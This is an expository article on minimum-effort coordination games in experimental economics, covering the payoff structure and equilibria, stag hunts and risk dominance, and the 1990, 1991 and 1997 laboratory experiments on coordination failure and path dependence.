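# Coordination failure and path dependence in minimum-effort games

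## The minimum-effort game and the choice among its equilibria

The minimum-effort game is a model from game theory in which each member of a group chooses how much effort to make without knowing what the others will choose. A player's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with the player's own effort. Many economists call this the weakest-link or weak-link game. It is a coordination game, meaning that players do well by matching one another's choices but could match them in several different ways.

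Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone has arrived has the structure of a minimum-effort game. All the members want the meeting to start on time, but waiting is tedious, so each prefers to arrive just as the last of the others does. If everybody comes on time, no member has a reason to change, and the same is true if everybody comes ten minutes late, since a member who turns up early only waits longer.

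Economists have run the game with paid volunteers since 1990, when groups of 14 to 16 students mostly fell to the lowest effort within ten rounds, although all of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen the highest. In some closely related games, groups instead stayed at the outcome of their first round. Both results bear on how a group settles on one stable outcome when several are possible.

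### The payoffs

The standard version of the game comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Players choose a whole number from 1 to 7, and in each round each of them earns, in dollars:

payoff = 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6

The 0.6 is there only to keep payoffs from going negative. Many later experimenters used the same payoffs or close variants, according to Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments. Worked out for every case, the formula gives this table:

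| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

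In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) interprets the minimum-effort game as a model of team production. The team shares its output equally, the slowest member determines that output, and any effort beyond that member's pace is wasted.

If everyone in a group chooses 4, each player earns $1.00. A player who moves up to 5 spends another 10 cents but leaves the minimum at 4. A player who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents but also lowers the minimum, which costs 20 cents. Either way, the player ends up with 90 cents. A one-unit move also loses the player 10 cents at every other common effort from 1 to 7, though a player at 1 can only move up and a player at 7 can only move down.

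A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and a strict one if any player who did so would lose. So each of the seven effort levels is a strict Nash equilibrium when everyone chooses it. An uneven set of choices cannot be an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum would save money by lowering their effort to it. Equilibria in which players choose at random also exist, but they are not strict. The argument requires only that a, the value of a unit of the minimum, is larger than b, the cost of a unit of one's own effort, and that b is larger than zero.

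When all players choose effort k, each earns 0.6 + 0.1k dollars, so equilibrium payoffs rise from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7. Every player ranks the equilibria in the same order, so economists call them Pareto-ranked. They call the one that pays every player the most, here effort 7, the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

This unanimity distinguishes the game from the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary free-rider problem, where a selfish person gains by shirking while the others work. In the minimum-effort game, shirking while the others work lowers the shirker's own earnings as well as theirs. The players' interests don't conflict, and no one gains when a group ends at effort 1.

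Economists call that outcome a coordination failure. Devetag and Ortmann note that the term has been used both for groups that fail to reach any equilibrium and for groups that reach one that is worse for every member than another available equilibrium. Van Huyck and his co-authors used the second meaning, which was then becoming the convention among macroeconomists, and most of the experimental literature followed them.

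### How sure a player has to be

If everyone prefers the top equilibrium, the only reason to choose less than 7 is doubt about what the other players will do. This doubt is called strategic uncertainty, and it is the only uncertainty the players face, since they know the rules and the payoffs.

To see how much doubt makes low effort the better choice, suppose players can choose only effort 7 or effort 1. Effort 1 pays $0.70 whatever the others do. Effort 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose 7, and $0.10 if even one of them does not. Let p be a player's estimate of the probability that all the others choose 7. The expected payoff of effort 7 is then 1.30p + 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 + 1.20p, which exceeds 0.70 only when p is greater than one half.

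The threshold is the same for groups of any size, but it is harder to meet in larger ones. If the others choose independently and each picks 7 with probability q, the chance that they all pick 7 in a group of n people is qⁿ⁻¹. For this chance to exceed one half, q must be above 0.5 in a pair and above about 0.95 in a group of 15.

| Group size | Probability of 7 that each other player must exceed | Expected payoff of choosing 7 if each other player does so with probability 0.9 |
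|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $1.18 |
| 3 | 0.71 | $1.07 |
| 5 | 0.84 | $0.89 |
| 9 | 0.92 | $0.62 |
| 15 | 0.95 | $0.37 |

The last column is perhaps more telling. A player who is 90 percent confident in each of the others should choose 7 in a group of up to seven people but 1 in a larger group, even though that confidence is the same in both cases.

With all seven efforts available, the rule is slightly more general. Raising effort by one unit always costs 10 cents, and it brings in 20 cents if every other player chooses at least the new level. Each further unit therefore pays as long as the player thinks it more likely than not that all the others will reach it, so the best effort is the median of the player's beliefs about the others' minimum. The threshold probability of one half is the ratio of b to a, and it would be lower if effort cost less. The rule assumes that players care only about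 average earnings, and a player who dislikes risk will want better odds.

The effect of group size depends on the assumption of independence. A player might instead think that the others are all much alike, so that either everybody sees the point of choosing 7 or nobody does. That player would consider unanimity as likely among 15 people as between two, so group size should not matter. Crawford argues that most people instead treat the highest effort as a good bet in a small group and a poor one in a large group. He adds that these beliefs are self-confirming, because if enough people hold them, the highest effort really is a poor bet in a large group.

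In his account, a player choosing 7 must see that it is the obvious choice and also think it more likely than not that all of the others will find it obvious enough. Each of the others is wondering the same thing about everybody else.

### Stag hunts, basins and risk

The version with two effort levels is much older than game theory. In 1755 Jean-Jacques Rousseau, discussing the origins of the social contract, described hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch smaller game alone. Game theorists now use this as a standard example, called the stag hunt. In Crawford's version, a hunter who hunts stag gets 2 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who hunts rabbits gets 1 regardless. It is an equilibrium for everyone to hunt stag, and also for everyone to hunt rabbits.

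Crawford used this example in 1991 to show how group size affects a population that adjusts over time. He assumed that whichever choice currently has the higher payoff becomes more common. He first let the hunters meet in random pairs. If a share f of the population hunts rabbits, hunting stag has an average payoff of 2(1 − f), which is more than the payoff of 1 from hunting rabbits as long as f is below one half. The population therefore moves to all stag if a majority hunt stag at the start, and to all rabbits if only a minority do. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points (or beliefs) from which play moves to it, and here each basin covers half the range.

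Then he let the whole population hunt together. A single rabbit hunter now leaves all the stag hunters with nothing, so hunting rabbits yields more unless everyone starts out hunting stag. That one point is the whole basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium. The equilibrium is still strict, because a lone deserter gets 1 instead of 2. But the stag hunters then get 0, and in an evolutionary model the deserter's choice spreads because it earns more than theirs.

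Crawford himself pointed out a gap in the argument when it is applied to people. In biology, a mutation produces the first deserter. But a person who expects everyone else to hunt the stag has no reason to desert, so the first to do so must doubt that the others will hunt it.

Several concepts are meant to describe how well an equilibrium withstands such doubt. The simplest is security, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. In the 1990 game, effort 1 guarantees $0.70 and effort 7 guarantees only $0.10, so a player faces what *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination* (Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel, 2002) describes as a trade-off between efficiency and safety. Devetag and Ortmann consider security a poor guide. Their criticism has some merit, because in a stag hunt security always favours the rabbit, however large the stag and however reliable the other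 hunters.

They prefer risk dominance, which takes the size of the stakes into account. The risk-dominant equilibrium is, roughly, the one that is a best response to the wider range of beliefs about what the others will do. With two players and two actions, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Devetag and Ortmann discuss a stag hunt in which the stag is worth 1,000 and the safe choice 800. A player who deviates alone from the stag equilibrium loses 200, which gives a product of 40,000. A player who deviates alone from the safe equilibrium loses 800, which gives a product of 640,000. The safe equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant, and a player needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the partner will hunt the stag before doing the same.

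If two players with the 1990 payoffs can choose only effort 7 or effort 1, a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 60 cents, so risk dominance favours neither. In a group of 15 it clearly favours effort 1, because effort 7 is the better choice only if q, the probability that each other player chooses 7, is above about 0.95.

All of this depends on the minimum determining the payoffs. The minimum and the median are both order statistics, meaning values at a given rank when a group's choices are sorted from lowest to highest. If the median determined the payoffs in a group of nine, four players could drop to effort 1 without changing it. The further the relevant rank is from the bottom, the more doubt players can have about one another's choices and still keep to the best equilibrium.

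When an equilibrium can survive some doubt about what others will choose, history may decide which equilibrium a group ends up in. Path dependence means that the final equilibrium depends on what happened in the early rounds, with the rules and payoffs unchanged. It is hard to establish because a group that starts low and stays low may have learned from its first round to expect low choices, or it may consist of cautious people who would have chosen low in every round anyway. Al-Ubaydli, an economist who has studied stag hunts with many players, makes this distinction between the effect of history and the effect of lasting traits, such as risk aversion, that keep bringing a group back to low choices. The two look the same, and only an experiment that varies the starting point while keeping the people comparable can tell them apart.

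### What theorists expected before 1990

The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria, called refinements, do not help here. They mostly test whether players who already expect an equilibrium would keep to it if, for example, others occasionally made small mistakes. Every strict equilibrium passes, so all seven equilibria in which players choose the same effort survive. Crawford objected in 1991 that such tests assume the shared expectation that players of a coordination game still have to form.

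In 1960 Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate through focal points, features of a situation that stand out to everyone even though a mathematical description leaves them out. He did not think that theory alone could identify them, and compared the attempt to proving by logic that a joke must be funny. Still, if any equilibrium of the minimum-effort game stands out, it is probably the one where everyone chooses the highest number. That equilibrium is best for everybody, and it was in the top left corner of the payoff table that players saw in the 1990 experiment.

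Work on public goods also gave reason for optimism. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered other rules, including a weakest-link rule under which the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone. For example, if each household on a low-lying island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected. A household that skimps floods itself along with its neighbours, so it has little incentive to free ride.

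Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected the least free riding under this rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. But in the experiments that produced this finding, players moved in turn and could see what earlier movers had done, which removed much of the strategic uncertainty players face when they all choose at once.

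Macroeconomists were less hopeful. In 1983 John Bryant proposed a game of this kind to model the demand failures Keynes described, in which an economy produces too little even though everyone would gain if all produced more. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, traced such failures to what they called strategic complementarities, meaning that each person does best by doing more when others do more. An economy with complementarities can have several equilibria, often Pareto-ranked, and it can remain in a bad one even though nobody is making a mistake. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) cite later models of bank runs, the spread of new technologies and competition in research that have the same structure. These models showed that a bad equilibrium was possible, but not how often real people would reach one or from what starting points.

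John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave the most ambitious answer, a general theory of equilibrium selection (1988) meant to pick out a single equilibrium in a very wide class of games. They used both payoff dominance and risk dominance, and gave priority to payoff dominance where the two disagreed. Their theory therefore predicts effort 7 in the 1990 game, in a pair or in a group of any size.

Crawford also derived what their theory predicts without that priority. The players then start from a naive belief that every effort is equally likely and reason from it to an equilibrium. In a pair, the median of that belief is 4, so both choose 4. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others choose 2 or more is (6/7)^14, about 12 percent, and the best reply is 1. For a large group, the theory therefore predicts either the highest or the lowest effort, depending on which principle comes first. When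 van Huyck and his colleagues had large groups of students play the game, 31 percent of the students chose 7 in the first round and 2 percent chose 1.

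## 1990: large groups fall to the lowest effort

In the 1990 experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues formed seven groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Each group played the minimum-effort game for ten rounds with the same members, who could not talk to each other. After each round, the experimenters normally announced only the lowest number that anyone in the group had chosen, so students did not know how many members had chosen it or how high the others had gone.

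Crawford reports that the students clearly understood the rules. They also had good reason to take the game seriously, since a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

### The first ten rounds

The students' first choices were widely scattered, with 31 percent choosing effort 7 and 2 percent choosing effort 1. Harsanyi and Selten's theory has two versions, one predicting that every player will choose 7 and the other that every player will choose 1, so both did badly in the first round. Crawford compares their success rates with the 14 percent that a random guess among seven numbers would achieve.

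In a group of this size, scattered choices almost guarantee a low minimum. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's summary in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, no group ever had a minimum above 4, and the minimum never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. In two of the seven groups, it was 1 in every round.

In the first round, a single student in each of those two groups chose 1, and everyone else chose a higher number. The seven groups of 14 to 16 had about 105 students in total, so the 2 percent who chose 1 were two people, and each of the two groups must have had one of them.

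No student who chose 7 in these ten rounds earned more than the 70 cents that effort 1 guarantees. No group's minimum exceeded 4, and at a minimum of 4, effort 7 also pays 70 cents. When the minimum was 1, students who chose 7 earned 10 cents.

Over ten rounds, each member of a group earns $13 if everyone plays 7 and $7 if everyone plays 1. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students had reached effort 1, and it was the most common choice in every group. The other 28 percent were still paying for higher effort that gained them nothing. Some of them may have hoped to lead the others upward, but when the experimenters announced only the minimum, the others couldn't see those higher choices.

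### Costless effort, and the return of the cost

Most of the groups then played a second game, in which effort no longer cost anything. Each player earned 60 cents plus 20 cents for every unit of the minimum, whatever their own effort, so if everyone chose 7, each would earn $2.00. This made effort 7 weakly dominant, meaning it never paid less than another choice and sometimes paid more.

In this game, 84 percent of the students chose 7 in the first round and 96 percent chose it by the fifth, even though a group could still get stuck at 1. If two members choose 1, neither can raise the minimum alone, so neither gains by choosing a higher number.

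Crawford takes this as evidence that the earlier fall did not happen because students misunderstood their incentives. If they had failed to see that everyone earns more when everyone chooses 7, they probably would not have moved to 7 so quickly once the cost was removed. The inference seems sound, though the costless game is also easier, because a player can choose well without predicting what the others will do.

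The experimenters then restored the cost of 10 cents per unit. Choices spread out again, then fell faster than the first time, and within five rounds 84 percent of the students were choosing effort 1. Crawford concludes that learning to anticipate the pattern does not help people escape it, and that experience may even strengthen it.

In some sessions the students finally played the costly game in pairs. The table gives the whole sequence.

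| Game | Cost per unit of effort | First choices | Later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group of 14–16 | 10 cents | 31% chose 7, 2% chose 1 | 72% at 1 by round 10 |
| Same group, costless effort | none | 84% chose 7 | 96% at 7 by round 5 |
| Same group, cost restored | 10 cents | widely spread | 84% at 1 by round 5 |
| Pairs with a fixed partner | 10 cents | varied | 90% at 7 within seven rounds |
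| Pairs with a new partner each round | 10 cents | 37% chose 7, 17% chose 4 | no clear trend |

### The same students in pairs

The experimenters drew the pairs at random from each large group, though one of these small groups had three members. The payoff table was the same as in the costly large-group game, and participants again heard only their own pair's minimum.

When partners stayed together, 90 percent of the students reached effort 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just seen their large group fall to the lowest effort twice. Many of these students must have ended at 1 in the large group, so general caution can't easily explain their low choices there.

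A pair can reach higher effort more easily than a large group. If one partner chooses 3 and the other 7, the lower player can raise the minimum alone, and both see the result immediately. In a large group where several members choose the lowest effort, one member's increase leaves the minimum unchanged, so the others cannot see it.

Waiting for others to raise their effort is also more likely to pay off in a pair than in a large group, where everyone else would have to raise theirs. A player who stays at 7 while the partner chooses 1 earns 10 cents a round instead of the 70 cents from choosing 1. Once the partner also chooses 7, each earns $1.30 a round, which is 60 cents more than at effort 1, so three rounds together at 7 make up for three rounds of waiting.

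Crawford thinks such calculations mattered much only in fixed pairs. In the other cases, he argues, students used past rounds mainly to predict what the others would do, without trying to influence them. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit point out that theories of equilibrium selection mostly concern a game played once, while repeated play in a fixed group can support outcomes that a single play cannot. Part of the fixed pairs' success may therefore have come from the continuing relationship rather than the small number of players.

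The pairs with changing partners help separate the two. These students also played in twos, but none could expect to benefit later from a partner's improvement. Their choices showed no clear trend, neither rising like those of the fixed pairs nor falling like those of the large groups.

Crawford explains why they did not fall. Under the 1990 payoffs, another unit of effort raises a player's expected earnings if the partner is more likely than not to match it. A player with a random partner therefore does best by choosing the pool's median effort. Two people at effort 1 in a pool of 16 barely change the median, so the others have little reason to react. In a single group of 16, the same two people would set the minimum for everyone.

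Crawford's account also suggests why these students settled so slowly. Each saw the minimum of only one pair per round, which is a noisy signal of the pool's median, so their beliefs about the median continued to differ.

Opening choices were fairly similar, with 31 percent of people choosing effort 7 in the large groups and 37 percent in the re-matched pairs. The students in pairs had more experience by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that group size mattered mostly after the first round, by affecting how people responded to what they saw.

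### Why the minimum kept falling

It is not obvious that the large groups had to end at 1, because each could have settled at its own first minimum. If a group's first minimum were 3, for example, and every member then moved to 3, the group would be at a strict equilibrium, and nobody would gain by leaving it.

Students who had chosen more than the minimum generally came only part of the way down to it. This alone would have slowed the group's descent without lowering the minimum. But some students chose a number below the last minimum. Only such a choice can lower the minimum, so at least one student must have made one in every group that started above 1.

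Undershooting need not be a mistake. A student who has just seen a minimum of 3 may suspect that somebody will choose a lower number in the next round. With these payoffs, the student can expect to earn more by going lower too whenever a further fall seems more likely than not, as it easily can in a large group.

Very few people need to act on such a belief for the minimum to fall. If each member independently had a one in ten chance of undershooting, the minimum would fall about 79 percent of the time in a group of 15, 61 percent in a group of nine, 47 percent in a group of six and 19 percent in a pair. The real difference between group sizes is probably larger, since people also have more reason to expect a fall when the group is large.

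The minimum rises only if all the members at the bottom move up in the same round. If there are three of them and each has an independent one in four chance of moving up, the chance that all three do so together is one in 64. A member who moves up alone loses 10 cents and usually doesn't change the next announcement, but a single member who moves below the minimum lowers the number announced to the whole group, and the others may then adjust down to it.

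Students above the minimum learned from the announcement how low the most cautious member had gone, while a student at the minimum learned only that nobody had gone lower, and could not tell whether the others were one step above or all at 7. But in a few sessions the experimenters announced every choice in the group, and Crawford judges from the comparison that this made little difference. Not knowing the others' past choices was therefore probably not the main cause of the fall. Even a student who can see that 14 of the 15 members chose 7 has to guess what the last one will do next.

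Crawford later turned this reasoning into a formal model of learning, which he fitted to the data.

### How much the starting point mattered

The groups' starting minimums ranged from 1 to 4, but they all ended with 1 as the most common choice. Crawford concludes that the large-group minimum-effort game had no history-dependence. He contrasts it with closely related games in which the median determined payoffs, where groups of nine stayed at their first-round median.

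His conclusion holds for the starting points that actually occurred. But no group began the costly game with a minimum above 4, so the experiment did not test what would happen to a large group that began with everyone at 7. Everyone choosing 7 is a strict equilibrium, so members who fully expected it to continue would have no reason to change their choice. They would have to be very confident in each other, because a single doubtful member could lower the minimum and lead the others to reduce their effort.

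The costless rounds came closest to providing such a start. Devetag and Ortmann report that efficient precedents, past outcomes that players use to predict each other's next choices, emerged in four of six sessions. They also report that effort still fell when the cost returned, so the precedents evidently did not help much.

The rounds with free effort were not a very informative precedent, though, because choosing 7 when effort is free doesn't show whether a player would still choose it when it costs 60 cents more than effort 1. The students also remembered their own group failing in ten rounds of the costly game. Those rounds had exactly the payoffs they now faced, so it was reasonable to give that experience more weight.

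The order of the games also matters here. The experimenters always ran the costly game first, so no group played it for the first time after succeeding in the costless game. The experiment was also not a strict test of path dependence, which would require different early rounds under the same payoffs. But the results after the cost returned do show that a large group can leave an efficient outcome very quickly once its members have a reason to doubt each other again.

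Most members of the fixed pairs rose to the highest effort, even though they had seen coordination fail twice in the costly game in the large group. A bad precedent therefore did not hold them back once the group was small and the partner stayed the same. Perhaps they treated the pair as a new situation, in which the failures of a group of 15 were a poor guide to what one partner would do.

### Groups of intermediate size

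The 1990 experiment tested no group sizes between three and 14. Later experimenters filled much of that gap, mostly because they needed an ordinary minimum-effort game as a baseline for some new treatment. Devetag and Ortmann list several experiments with the 1990 payoff table and groups of 6 to 14 people, in which choices fell toward the lowest effort in the same way. Other experimenters found the same pattern with similar payoffs and slightly more or fewer effort levels.

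Crawford cites a 1989 experiment outside the Texas laboratory, by Isaac and co-authors, that used a similar game and produced similar results. Crawford adds that simplified versions are easy to reproduce informally.

Groups of six behave like groups of 15, which fits how strategic uncertainty grows with group size. To choose 7 over 1, a player needs a confidence of 0.50 in the other player in a pair, 0.87 in each of the others in a group of six, and 0.95 in a group of 15. Most of the added difficulty is therefore already present with six players.

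The evidence is thinner for groups of three to five. Brandts and Cooper studied an experimental firm in which four workers choose among five effort levels, and Devetag and Ortmann count this work among the replications of the fall to the lowest effort. But Brandts and Cooper used different payoffs from those in the 1990 experiments, so their results cannot show how much of the failure was due to group size. Comparisons across laboratories have the same problem, because the number of rounds and the information given to players also often differ. The effect of size is clearest at the extremes, where fixed groups of 14 to 16 fell to the lowest effort and fixed pairs of the same students mostly rose to the highest.

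### Two-player games with changing partners

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross published a separate set of coordination experiments in 1990. Each game had two players, and the researchers rotated or randomly re-matched partners so that a session was a series of one-shot games. Devetag and Ortmann treat these experiments and those of van Huyck and his co-authors as the two starting points of the experimental literature.

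Several of the games contained an ordinary stag hunt, with one equilibrium that was better for both players and another that was safer. The experimenters added a third action that was dominated, meaning that a player could do better with another action whatever the partner did. In some of the games, but not all, two players who both chose this third action would still have earned more than in either equilibrium, like two cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs of the stag hunt inside the larger game stayed the same.

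A rational player should never choose a dominated action or expect a rational partner to choose it, so the third action should be irrelevant and only the stag hunt should matter. The experimenters wanted to know whether players would then always choose the better of the stag hunt's two equilibria. According to Devetag and Ortmann, players mostly avoided the dominated action but did not always choose the better equilibrium.

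In 1992 the same four experimenters tested the stag hunt without the third action, with payoffs of 1,000 and 800. When the players could not communicate, coordination failure was widespread. A player in that game has to be more than 80 percent sure that the partner will hunt the stag before doing the same, while the equivalent threshold for a pair in the two-choice version of the 1990 minimum-effort game is 50 percent. That difference may help explain why the re-matched pairs of van Huyck and his co-authors showed no clear trend, while the players in the 1992 stag hunt mostly failed to coordinate.

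Both sets of results count against the idea that two people will find the better equilibrium just because there are only two of them. In the 1990 experiment, the pairs that reliably moved to higher effort were those whose members stayed together. Devetag and Ortmann also think that changing partners was an important reason for the poor coordination in the experiments by Cooper and his co-authors. Many economists nevertheless took the two sets of experiments as evidence that coordination failure is common, an interpretation that Devetag and Ortmann later disputed.

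## 1991–1997: games in which the first rounds decide the outcome

Crawford uses a faculty meeting to illustrate the difference between games in which the minimum determines the payoffs and games in which the median does. One latecomer can hold up a meeting that needs everyone present, but not one that needs only half of the members. After their 1990 experiment, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied the median game. This time the groups did not fall to the lowest effort level, and each group's first round determined its final outcome.

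### Nine players and a median

The new experiment appeared in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*. Groups of nine people chose efforts from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, and could not talk to each other. After each round the experimenters announced the median, which is the fifth number when the nine choices are sorted. In the leading version of the game, each player earned, in dollars:

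payoff = 0.1 × (median) − 0.05 × (median − own effort)² + 0.6

A player does best by matching the median. Missing it by one unit in either direction costs 5 cents, by two units 20 cents and by three units 45 cents. The seven equilibria pay the same amounts as in the 1990 game. The main difference is in large misses, such as choosing 7 when the median is 1, which loses the player $1.10.

The experimenters wanted to know what would guide players' choices. Effort 7 offers the highest equilibrium payoff. Effort 3 is the safest choice, because it never pays less than 50 cents. From the second round on, players could also use the previous round's median as a precedent.

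Crawford reports that groups always ended at the equilibrium given by their first-round median, which varied from group to group and was usually inefficient. In the leading version, all six groups ended below effort 7. Devetag and Ortmann add that groups did not settle on the safest equilibrium either. They also report that Blume and Ortmann, and Cachon and Camerer, later obtained the same result with the same payoffs.

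The other two versions help show which features of the payoffs mattered. In one, the higher equilibria still paid more, but a player who missed the median received the same payoff no matter by how much. In the other, the penalty still grew with the distance from the median, but all seven equilibria paid the same.

| Version | Do higher equilibria pay more? | Penalty for missing the median | First choices |
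|---|---|---|---|
| Leading version | yes | grows with the square of the distance | 15% chose 7 |
| Flat penalty | yes | the same for every miss | 52% chose 7 |
| No premium | no | grows with the square of the distance | 41% chose 4 |

The payoffs clearly affected people's first choices. In the leading version, a middling effort of 4 is a good hedge because it pays at least 85 cents for any median from 3 to 7. With the flat penalty, a near miss pays no more than a wide one, so hedging is pointless and more people tried for the best equilibrium.

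But groups kept their first median in all three versions, including the one with a flat penalty for large misses and the one in which no equilibrium was better than another. The persistence therefore seems to come from each player's incentive to match the median, which all three versions share. If the last median was 4 and everyone expects 4 again, everyone chooses 4.

A group can see that it is in a poor equilibrium and still be unable to leave. When all nine players choose 4, each earns $1.00, 30 cents less than if they all chose 7. A player who moves up alone to 5 earns 95 cents, and the announced median is still 4. Five of the nine would have to move up in the same round to raise it.

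### Why one player can move a minimum but not a median

In the median game, the same arithmetic keeps one player from lowering the group's outcome. If eight players choose 7 and one chooses 1, the median is 7 and the minimum is 1. In the median game, the lone player earns much less than the others and has a strong incentive to return to 7. In the minimum-effort game, that player earns 70 cents and the others earn 10 cents each, so the others have an incentive to change.

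One player has a little more influence on the median when the group has not yet agreed. Suppose the nine choices are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, so that the median is 5. If one of the players at 7 drops to 1, the median falls to 4. A single player can shift the median no further than the next number in the ranking, but can pull the minimum down to any level.

This difference matters most when many players are slightly unsure of each other. If nine players are all at effort 4 and each has an independent one in ten chance of going lower, the minimum falls in more than half of rounds. The median falls only if at least five players go lower, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand rounds. Deviations in opposite directions also tend to cancel out in a median, because a player who goes too high offsets one who goes too low.

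Crawford uses the term drift for the systematic movement of a group's play in one direction while its members are still uncertain about each other. In the large minimum-effort groups, downward drift was strong enough to erase the first-round differences between groups. He finds no drift in the median groups, so their first-round differences lasted.

However, Devetag and Ortmann point out that the two games differ in the cost of a miss as well as in the order statistic, which complicates the comparison. In the 1990 game, each unit of effort above the minimum costs 10 cents. In the leading median game, a miss of one unit costs half as much, but a miss of six units costs $1.80 instead of 60 cents. They think these harsh penalties may offset some or all of the median's greater robustness. The median groups were also smaller, with nine members instead of 14 to 16. Groups stayed at their first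 median in the flat-penalty version too, which partly answers this objection but does not show how much of the contrast with 1990 is due to the median alone.

### The continental divide

In the median game of 1991, groups stayed roughly where they began. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, designed a game in which groups would move far from their starting point, in a direction that depended on where they started. They wanted to test a prediction of fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which players expect the others to keep choosing as they have in the past and pick the best reply. Under this rule, groups that start on opposite sides of a certain median will move apart.

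*Overview of Behavioral Game Theory* (Crawford, 2015) describes an experiment in which ten separate groups of seven people played 15 rounds, with each person choosing a whole number from 1 to 14 in every round. A table gave each player's payoff for every combination of their own choice and the group's median, and the experimenters announced the median after each round. The economist Colin Camerer later named this the continental divide game, after the ridge that separates water flowing to one ocean from water flowing to another.

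Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, reprint the payoffs. There are two stable equilibria. If everyone chooses 3, each player earns 60 cents a round, and if everyone chooses 12, each earns $1.12. The divide lies between medians of 7 and 8, as a few of the payoffs in cents show:

| Own choice | If the median is 7 | If the median is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 1 |
| 5 | **83** | 46 |
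| 7 | 78 | 75 |
| 8 | 69 | 83 |
| 10 | 40 | **89** |
| 12 | −5 | 78 |

The best reply is below the median when the median is from 4 to 7 and above it when the median is from 8 to 11. For example, the best reply to a median of 7 is 5, and the best reply to a median of 8 is 10. A group whose median starts at 7 or lower is therefore in the basin of attraction of the equilibrium at 3, and a group whose median starts at 8 or higher is in the basin of the equilibrium at 12.

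Two imaginary groups of seven players make the same first choices, except for one player. In the first group, the players choose 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so the median is 7. In the second group, one player chooses 8 instead of 7, so the median is 8. From then on, everyone in both groups picks the best reply to the previous round's median. The table shows what happens to the player whose first choice differed.

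| Round | First group: choice | Earnings | Second group: choice | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | $0.78 | 8 | $0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | $0.69 | 10 | $0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | $0.65 | 11 | $1.05 |
| 4 to 15 | 3 | $0.60 each round | 12 | $1.12 each round |
| Total | | $9.32 | | $16.30 |

One step by one player, worth 5 cents in the first round, makes a difference of $6.98 by the end. The difference is almost as large for the other members of the two groups, although they all made identical first choices.

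In both groups, each player adjusts sensibly to the last announcement, and the adjustments reinforce one another. In the first group, a player who moves from 7 to 5 expects to earn 83 cents, but everyone else moves too, the median falls to 5, and each of them earns 69 cents. They then choose 4, expecting 71 cents, and earn 65. In the second group, players who move to 10 expect 89 cents and earn 98.

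The real groups were slower and less regular, but they divided as predicted. Of the ten groups, the five that started at a median of 8 or more all ended close to 12, and the five that started at 7 or less all ended close to 3. Van Huyck and his co-authors describe the low groups as "striking examples of coordination failure growing from small historical accidents".

According to Camerer and colleagues, most early choices were between 5 and 10. Nobody chose a number from 1 to 4 in the early rounds, but these choices were common later. Choices of 7 to 9 were frequent at first and rare by the end. Players also settled more tightly around 12 than around 3.

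These first choices are roughly what one would expect from people who think only a step or two ahead. In Camerer and colleagues' model, some players choose at random, others respond to those players, and others respond to a mixture of the two. The model predicts that first choices will cluster between 5 and 9, on both sides of the divide. It therefore predicts that some groups will end high and others low, but not which ones. Crawford similarly concludes that even when a group is certain to reach an equilibrium, we can't predict which one any better than we can predict the group's first median.

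Crawford also notes that almost any learning rule in which people adjust toward higher payoffs would produce the same split. The experiment is therefore good evidence that basins of attraction describe how groups behave, but it provides little evidence about how the players learn.

The experimenters did not assign the starting medians in 1991 or 1997, so lasting differences between the members of different groups, such as how optimistic they were, might still explain where the groups ended.

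The 1997 results are hard to explain by the members' characters alone. People who ended at 3 or 4 had not started there, so a fixed taste for low numbers cannot explain their later choices. They moved to low numbers because these had become the best reply to the medians they saw. The members' characters may well have influenced the first median, but after that the median and the payoffs mostly determined what people chose. A stricter test would assign people's first choices.

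### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often describe all these results as groups getting stuck in bad equilibria. That description combines three claims, any one of which can be true without the others: the outcome depends on the starting point, a group stays at an equilibrium once it has settled there, and the outcome is reliably bad.

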